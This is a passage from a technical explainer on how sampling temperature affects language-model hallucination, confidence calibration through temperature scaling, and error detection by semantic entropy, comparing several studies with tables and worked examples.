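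The scoring affects how large this trade looks. Ivgi and colleagues counted a false item as a hallucination the first time it appeared and as a repetition after that. A model that lists the five correct colours and then writes "purple" 20 times gets one hallucination and 19 repetitions, while a model that lists the same five and then 20 different wrong colours gets 20 hallucinations. Both lists are useless after the fifth line, but a reader is more likely to notice the repeated error.

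Greedy decoding (T = 0) did not make the models admit ignorance. When the researchers replaced the subjects of 100 questions with invented names, such as a manga artist who does not exist, the Pythia models never declined to answer. Invented facts made up about 15% of the answers from models with fewer than a billion weights and more than 30% from larger ones, which repeated themselves less. A larger model can therefore seem to hallucinate more at T = 0 simply because it is better at producing a plausible new item.

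### Why the results differ

The tests differ in where the model has to find the facts and in who decides whether it got them right:

| Study | Source of the facts | Judge | Effect of lowering T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | A photograph | A small tuned model that saw only captions | Hallucination fell from 35.9% to 24.7% |
| Luo and colleagues | A passage in the prompt | A small tuned model | Large fall from high T, then little change |
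| Yuan and colleagues | A molecule's text code | Consistency with another model's description | Consistency rose |
| Pan and colleagues | The model's memory | GPT-5.6-Sol, with the documented values | No significant change in complete recall |
| Seo and colleagues | The model's memory | A model with web search | Slight improvement or none |
| Indukuri and Agrawal | A résumé in the prompt | Fixed rules | No clear change |

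The three studies that found a benefit all gave the model the material to describe or use. The two tests of memory found little or none. A plausible explanation is that a model with the facts in its prompt usually ranks the right words first, so more of its errors come from sampling a lower-ranked word. A model that never learned a date is unlikely to rank the right one first, even at a low temperature. The résumé study doesn't fit the pattern, perhaps because its prompts also contained an advertisement that led the model to depart from the facts. Six studies are too few to establish this explanation, and they differ in many other ways.

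One difference between studies is the range of temperatures they test. A study that raises the temperature until the text becomes incoherent will find a large effect, but that result is little help in choosing between 0.7 and 0. Truncation can also narrow the effective range. The recommended settings for the Qwen and Gemma models include top-p and top-k, so their answers at T = 1 in the memory test probably excluded the least likely tokens. Truncation can't fully explain why their results barely changed, because GPT-OSS-120B's results barely changed either, and its recommended settings have no such cut-off.

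The age and size of the models may also matter. The picture and dialogue studies used models from 2023 and 2024, many of them small. The four models in the 2026 memory test had 31 to 120 billion weights and normally reason before they answer, which gives them a chance to correct mistakes. But the biomedical study also found little effect, and it used small base models from 2024, so small, older models aren't always sensitive to temperature.

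The size of the measured effect also depends on whether a study counts claims or whole answers. Suppose an answer makes 30 claims, and lowering the temperature cuts the chance that each one is false from 2% to 1%. Accuracy per claim rises only from 98% to 99%, but if the errors are independent, the share of answers with at least one false claim drops from 45% to 26%. The picture study counted whole descriptions and the biomedical study counted claims, so the same change would look much larger in the picture study.

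Length matters for the same reason. When Wang and colleagues raised the maximum length of mPLUG-Owl's descriptions from 128 tokens to 1,024, the share of descriptions with hallucinations rose from 33.1% to 37.0%, and the false details tended to appear towards the end. A temperature change that also changes the length of answers can therefore alter the hallucination rate without making any single claim more reliable.

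### What a fair test would count

A single answer per question can give an average, but it can't show what the average consists of. Let w be the share of questions that greedy decoding gets right. On those questions, let s be the average chance of a slip at temperature T. On the others, let c be the average chance that sampling at T produces the right answer. If the model never abstains, then

error rate at T − error rate at 0 = w s − (1 − w) c

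The first term is the harm done by random sampling and the second is the good it does. If the difference is close to zero, the two terms are about equal, but both could be large. Suppose greedy decoding gets 60 of 100 questions right, and sampling gets a third of the answers to those 60 wrong and half the answers to the other 40 right. Each term is then 20%. The error rate is 40% at both temperatures, but greedy decoding gets the same 40 questions wrong every time. With sampling, a user who asks one of those 40 questions again has an even chance of getting the right answer.

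The problems in the existing studies suggest how to design a better test:

1. Use questions that a trusted source can settle, and include some with no answer, such as questions about invented people. On these, admitting ignorance is the correct response.
2. Record the greedy answer to each question, and repeat it a few times to check that the server gives the same answer.
3. Draw perhaps 20 answers to each question at several temperatures, including one high enough to disturb the text. Keep the prompt, the truncation settings and the length limit the same.
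4. Sort every answer into one of six groups: right, abstention, sampling slip, settled error, another wrong answer, or unusable text. Treat different wordings of the same answer as one.
5. Have people check some of the judge's verdicts at each temperature without knowing which temperature produced them. A judge that reacts to style could otherwise create a trend or hide one.
6. Calculate the margin of error from the number of separate facts, not the number of answers. The 1,094 questions in the memory test came from only 402 disagreements between sources, and 20 answers to one question tell us about only one fact.

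Twenty draws are enough to find most of the alternatives that matter to a user. Five draws would miss an answer with a 10% chance per draw 59% of the time, while twenty would miss it only 12% of the time. For measuring a small change in the average, adding questions is better than adding draws. If 41 of 1,094 questions switch when the temperature changes, the 95% margin of error on the difference is a little over one percentage point. That is larger than any change in complete recall in the memory test, so the result rules out a large effect better than a small one.

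### Supplying facts and allowing "I don't know"

When the model lacks a fact, it has to come from another source. In retrieval, a system searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt, which can change the model's most likely answer.

Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, argue that lowering the temperature can make answers to industrial tasks more repeatable but can't correct errors caused by missing or outdated knowledge, so they did not test it as a remedy. One remedy they tested, similar to retrieval, added structured information from a device registry to the prompt. In 100 runs of the same task with GPT-5, the answer produced with the registry information was judged better than the ordinary answer every time. With an added glossary of technical abbreviations, the answer was judged better in 77 of 100 comparisons.

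Those results are less conclusive than they look, because the 100 trials repeated one task and GPT-5 judged its own answers. A verdict of "better" could reflect more detail or fewer false statements, and Freeman and colleagues say that it doesn't establish correctness. They did not vary the temperature, so the study can't show how the effects of the two remedies compare in size.

The résumé study allows a direct comparison between changing the temperature and another remedy, although that remedy was an instruction rather than new information. At T = 0, Indukuri and Agrawal told the model to keep every bullet point, leave qualifications unchanged, invent no companies and keep figures realistic for the period. Detected errors fell from 62 to none, whereas the largest difference between any two temperatures was 19. The résumé already contained the true history, so the instruction only had to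 make the model follow it rather than the advertisement.

Lowering the temperature seemed to help only once other safeguards were in place. With the instruction, a list of technology release dates and several automatic checks, detected errors rose from 3 at T = 0 to 6 at T = 1, and technologies that came too late for the role rose from 1 to 4. In one case, the model respected the dates at T = 0, but at T = 1 it gave a bank analyst experience with vector databases in a job that ended in 2019. These results would fit if the safeguards had turned consistent errors into occasional ones, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

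Supplying the facts does not eliminate hallucination either. In the dialogue study, every model had the relevant passage in its prompt, yet at T = 1 the judge flagged hallucinations in 2.8% of GPT-4o's replies and 13.4% of Qwen1.5-7B's. The judge also missed most of the hallucinations that GPT-4 would have reported.

Permission to abstain helps only if the model uses it. Ivgi and colleagues showed their models examples of lists that ended with an abstention instead of invented items, but the models still invented items. Instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B stopped early or changed the subject more often, so it produced fewer facts overall, but it invented about the same share of them.

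## Can temperature make a model's confidence match its accuracy?

Temperature can often bring a model's reported probabilities close to its accuracy, but an overconfident model needs a higher temperature. In this technique, called temperature scaling, a developer fits the temperature on questions with known answers, then uses it to recalculate the probability that the system reports. This does not change the text of the answer, including any percentage or hedge that states its confidence.

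### Fitting T to known answers

Suppose a model answers many two-option questions. It always assigns 90% probability to one option, but that option is right only 70% of the time. All the answers have the same confidence, so the calibration error is the gap between confidence and accuracy, 20 percentage points.

To report 70%, the system has to reduce the odds from 9 to 1 to 7 to 3. Temperature divides the log-odds, so

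T = log 9 / log(7/3) = 2.20 / 0.85 ≈ 2.6

| T | Reported probability | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 70% | 29 points | 1.33 |
| 1 | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 0.76 |
| 2.6 | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 0.61 |
| 5 | 61% | 70% | 9 points | 0.63 |

Setting T = 0.5 makes the answer look surer without making it right more often, so the mismatch grows.

In practice, confidence varies from question to question, and developers can't solve for T so directly. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, introduced temperature scaling as a way to calibrate neural networks. They chose the T that minimises the average log loss on a set of labelled examples:

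L(T) = −(1/n) Σ log p_T(correct answer to question i)

The loss is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. In the table, it is lowest at the temperature that removes the calibration error.

Correcting an underconfident model requires a temperature below 1. If a model gives its preferred option 70% and is right 90% of the time, the same calculation gives T = 0.39. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) point out in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that if the model gets every labelled question right, the loss keeps falling as T approaches 0, so fitting T pushes the model towards complete certainty. With a small labelled set, the perfect score may be luck. One safeguard is to forbid values of T below 1, but this also prevents correcting an underconfident model.

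Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling on networks that classify pictures and documents. For a 110-layer network that sorted pictures into 100 categories, it cut the calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3% without changing any of the network's choices. A more flexible method, which could adjust each category's logit separately and mix the logits, raised the error to 25.5% because it fitted the small labelled set too closely. It could also change the network's choices. Mattei and Loureiro proved that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that always keeps the top answer.

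The same study suggests why networks become overconfident. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can reduce the loss further by making the network more certain. For the picture network, this last stage of training improved accuracy on new pictures but made its probabilities worse.

A single T can correct only an overall tendency toward overconfidence or underconfidence. Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to its answers on history questions and is right 70% of the time, but assigns 70% to its answers on geography questions and is right 90% of the time. If every question has two options, its confidence is higher for history than for geography at any T. Correcting both requires a different T for each subject.

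### A temperature for each token

Chat models often need a correction as large as the one in the 90% example. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that a model trained by reinforcement learning on human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, and that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on several tests. This kind of training tends to concentrate a model's predictions on the behaviour that earned the most reward.

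In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued that one T is too crude for whole sentences. Most tokens in an answer are connecting words and only a few carry the fact, so a T fitted to all of them mostly reflects the words that matter least. Their method adds a layer that uses the model's internal activations to predict a temperature for each token. As with a single T, the ranking of the tokens stays the same.

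They also changed the loss. When the model's top token is right, training raises its probability as usual. When the top token is wrong, training pushes the distribution towards equal probabilities. Ordinary log loss can instead sharpen the distribution when the top token is wrong. In the earlier example, a wrong answer led the right one by 40% to 35%. Lowering T to 0.5 reduces the loss because the right answer gains probability, but it also raises the wrong answer to 56%.

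Xie and colleagues trained the extra layer on general instructions and answers, then measured calibration on three unrelated tests. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. These are the calibration errors in percentage points:

| Model | Test | No correction | One fitted T | Adaptive T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
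| Llama-2-7B | MMLU | 29.8 | 27.0 | 12.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | TriviaQA | 22.1 | 18.7 | 6.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | TruthfulQA | 50.7 | 49.2 | 19.7 |
| Qwen-7B | MMLU | 14.1 | 9.3 | 5.0 |
| Qwen-7B | TriviaQA | 27.2 | 26.9 | 25.4 |
| Qwen-7B | TruthfulQA | 37.2 | 31.3 | 16.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | MMLU | 22.8 | 17.5 | 9.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | TriviaQA | 15.0 | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | TruthfulQA | 48.4 | 44.3 | 19.2 |

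Adaptive scaling had the lowest calibration error in all nine rows, though its lead on TriviaQA was small for two of the models. The method only recalculated the probabilities of answers the original models had already given. Llama-2-7B therefore still got 68% of the TruthfulQA questions wrong, but its probabilities reflected that error rate more closely.

### Confidence in a meaning

A model can spread its probability over many wordings of one answer, so the probability of any one wording is a poor measure of the model's confidence in the meaning. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, tested whether fitting T on tokens also calibrates confidence in meanings. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the group with the highest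 confidence as the model's answer. The simplest of their seven confidence measures is a group's share of the ten samples.

Here the fitted T changes both how the model writes the answers and how the system scores them, so the system's final answer can change, unlike in the method of Guo and colleagues.

They compared the two fixed temperatures that earlier studies had used, 1 and 0.5, with a single fitted T and with the per-token method of Xie and colleagues. They fitted both corrections separately for each model and dataset, using about 60,000 questions, and tested them on 2,000 others. These are the calibration errors, in percentage points, for the simplest measure on two sets of questions that the models answered from memory:

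| Model | Questions | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | One fitted T | Adaptive T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 18.4 | 7.0 | 4.9 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | 35.6 | 15.8 | 5.7 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 30.8 | 16.5 | 8.0 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural Questions | 48.7 | 31.9 | 15.5 | 31.5 |
| Ministral-8B | TriviaQA | 17.5 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 15.2 |
| Ministral-8B | Natural Questions | 30.0 | 8.7 | 5.5 | 13.9 |

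The fitted T was best in five of the six rows and nearly tied in the other. Neither fixed temperature was reliable, since T = 0.5 worked well for Ministral but left Qwen with a 32-point error on Natural Questions.

It is hard to explain why the calibration error was lower at T = 0.5 than at T = 1. Qwen answered only about a third of the Natural Questions correctly, so the error of 49 points at T = 1 must come mainly from overconfidence. Lowering T to 0.5 would normally make the samples agree more and worsen the overconfidence, as in the 90% example. These results are therefore weak evidence for preferring 0.5 to 1 in general. The case for fitting T on labelled questions doesn't depend on which of the two settings did better.

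Lamb and colleagues also rank the two corrections in the opposite order from Xie and colleagues, though both teams attribute the weaker method's results to connecting words. Xie and colleagues argue that these words dominate the fit of a single T, while Lamb and colleagues argue that a per-token method fits them too closely. Differences between the tests could explain both results. Lamb and colleagues fitted T on short answers from the same dataset as the test, and a larger share of the tokens in short answers carries the fact. Xie and colleagues fitted it on long, general answers and then tested it on a different task. A single T may be enough when the labelled questions closely resemble those users will ask.

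Useful confidence needs both calibration and discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gives two answers, one right and one wrong. If it assigns 50% confidence to both, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which is right. A model that assigns 90% to the wrong answer and 99% to the right one discriminates perfectly but is badly overconfident.

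The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. A third dataset, SQuAD, supplied a passage containing the answer to each question, and Qwen got 94% of these questions right. At T = 1, its calibration error was about 5 points, so there was little to correct, but its AUROC was only 0.53. AUROC rose to 0.62 at T = 0.5 and 0.73 with the fitted T.

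### Detecting errors by asking again

Some systems don't need a calibrated percentage, only a warning that an answer may be wrong. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a method that looks for disagreement in meaning:

1. Sample ten answers to the question at T = 1, with top-p and top-k truncation.
2. Ask a language model whether each pair of answers imply each other. If they do, put them in the same group.
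3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, or simply count the answers.
4. Calculate the entropy of the groups.

The result is called semantic entropy:

SE = −Σ_c P(c) log P(c)

where P(c) is the share of group c. High semantic entropy suggests that the model is guessing.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated from the wordings without grouping them by meaning. The grouping can still go wrong, as in one example where the system put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups and treated the model as uncertain about when a television service began.

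The method needs random sampling to work. Suppose a model faces three questions. It knows the answer to one and gives it 98%, with a single wrong alternative at 2%. On another it is guessing, and divides its probability 40, 30, 20 and 10% among four answers, with a wrong one in the lead. On the last it makes a settled error, with 98% on the wrong answer and 2% on the right one. If each answer is one token, the entropies in bits are:

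| Question | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known answer | 0 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Guess | 0 | 1.56 | 1.85 | 1.96 |
| Settled error at 98% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.54 |

At T = 0, all three look equally certain, so the signal disappears. At T = 0.5 or 1, the guess stands out. It is also a settled error because its leading answer is wrong, but that answer's lead is small enough for sampling to reveal the uncertainty.

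The error at 98% looks exactly like the known answer at every temperature. The chance that ten samples all repeat the error falls from 82% at T = 1 to 26% at T = 2, but it falls by the same amount for the known answer. Farquhar and colleagues say their method targets arbitrary errors, which change from run to run, and does not catch errors a model makes consistently.

### How detection depends on the temperature

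The best temperature for detecting errors varies with the model and the task. *Monte Carlo Temperature* (Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues, 2025) tested semantic entropy and several related methods on four open models and four sets of questions. With semantic entropy, Falcon-40B's errors were easiest to detect at T = 0.6 on trivia and at T = 0.3 on maths problems. For the smaller Falcon-7B-Instruct, the best temperature on trivia was 1.0.

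Their remedy is to sample each answer to a question at a different temperature. For five answers, they used 0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775 and 1. They compared the results with those at the best fixed temperature for each model and dataset, chosen with hindsight. The mixture fell short of those results by 3.8% on average. The fixed temperature that had worked best on other models and datasets fell short by 5.3%, and a randomly chosen one by 5.9%.

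The average advantage is small, and the mixture sometimes did much worse than the best temperature. With semantic entropy on trivia, Mistral-7B had an AUROC of 0.75 with the mixture and 0.82 at the best temperature. The best temperature's score is partly luck, because the researchers chose that temperature using the test results. The mixture is most useful when a developer has no labelled questions for choosing a temperature.

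A higher temperature doesn't always make detection better. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, studied seven datasets and four models, the newest of which was GPT-5.4. They used only what a developer can obtain through a programming interface, namely the sampled answers and some token probabilities. For each dataset, they trained classifiers that combined disagreement in meaning with token-level uncertainty, and they varied the sampling temperature from 0.3 to 1.2:

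| Questions | AUROC at T = 0.5 | AUROC at T = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | 0.63 | 0.71 |

HotpotQA questions require a model to combine several facts. As the temperature rose, the share of questions on which all the samples had the same meaning fell from 89% to 79%, so the classifiers had more disagreement to use. AmbigQA questions can have several valid answers. For example, the size of a criminal jury depends on the jurisdiction, so 6 and 12 can both be right, and extra variety on such questions is not a sign of error. With only about 200 questions in each dataset, the HotpotQA gain could be due to chance, but the AmbigQA drop is too large to dismiss easily as chance.

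In the main tests, at T = 1, the samples often agreed with one another even when the model hallucinated. Depending on the dataset, all the samples formed a single group for 39% to 99% of the questions on which the model hallucinated, so semantic entropy was zero. Semantic entropy's AUROC for GPT-5.4 ranged from 0.48 to 0.62, well below the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues had found with older models and other questions.

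Some of this agreement may come from the grouping method. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by a numerical measure of similarity, which can put two answers in the same group when they differ only in a year or a digit. When all the answers to a question fell into one group, the median uncertainty computed from token probabilities was higher for hallucinated answers than for correct ones on six of the seven datasets. But 21% to 56% of these hallucinated answers had lower uncertainty than the typical correct answer.

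Mattei and Loureiro showed that lowering T at every token can, unexpectedly, increase the entropy of the complete text. In the earlier example, opening A had one continuation and the likelier opening B had ten. Halving T makes B more common without narrowing the choice among the ten, so the entropy of the complete answers rises from 2.96 to 3.19 bits. If those ten answers have different meanings, semantic entropy rises too.

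### One temperature for answers and another for doubt

The model that gives 90% and is right 70% of the time shows why a system may need two temperatures. Greedy decoding always picks the model's top option and is right on 70% of the questions. Sampling at T = 2.6 picks that option only 70% of the time, so accuracy falls to 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). But that 70% share matches the accuracy of the greedy answer, so the system does best if it answers at T = 0 and uses samples at T = 2.6 to measure confidence. For longer answers, sampling at such a high temperature would usually produce nonsense, so the temperature used to measure confidence has to be lower.

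Farquhar and colleagues already used one temperature to measure the model's uncertainty (T = 1) and another to draw the answer they judged for accuracy (T = 0.1). Cecere and colleagues also judged an answer drawn at T = 0.1.

Lamb and colleagues favour using one set of samples both to measure uncertainty and to choose the answer, which comes from the largest or most confident group. A separate greedy answer may not belong to that group, so the measured uncertainty may apply to a different answer. With Qwen on Natural Questions, one version of this approach had an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.74 for a separate greedy answer. The comparison slightly favours the single set, because they counted a group as correct if any of up to four answers drawn from it was correct.

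A developer can test both designs on labelled questions from the intended task. The answering temperature should be the one that gives the most accurate answers, and the sampling temperature should be the one at which disagreement between samples best separates right answers from wrong ones.
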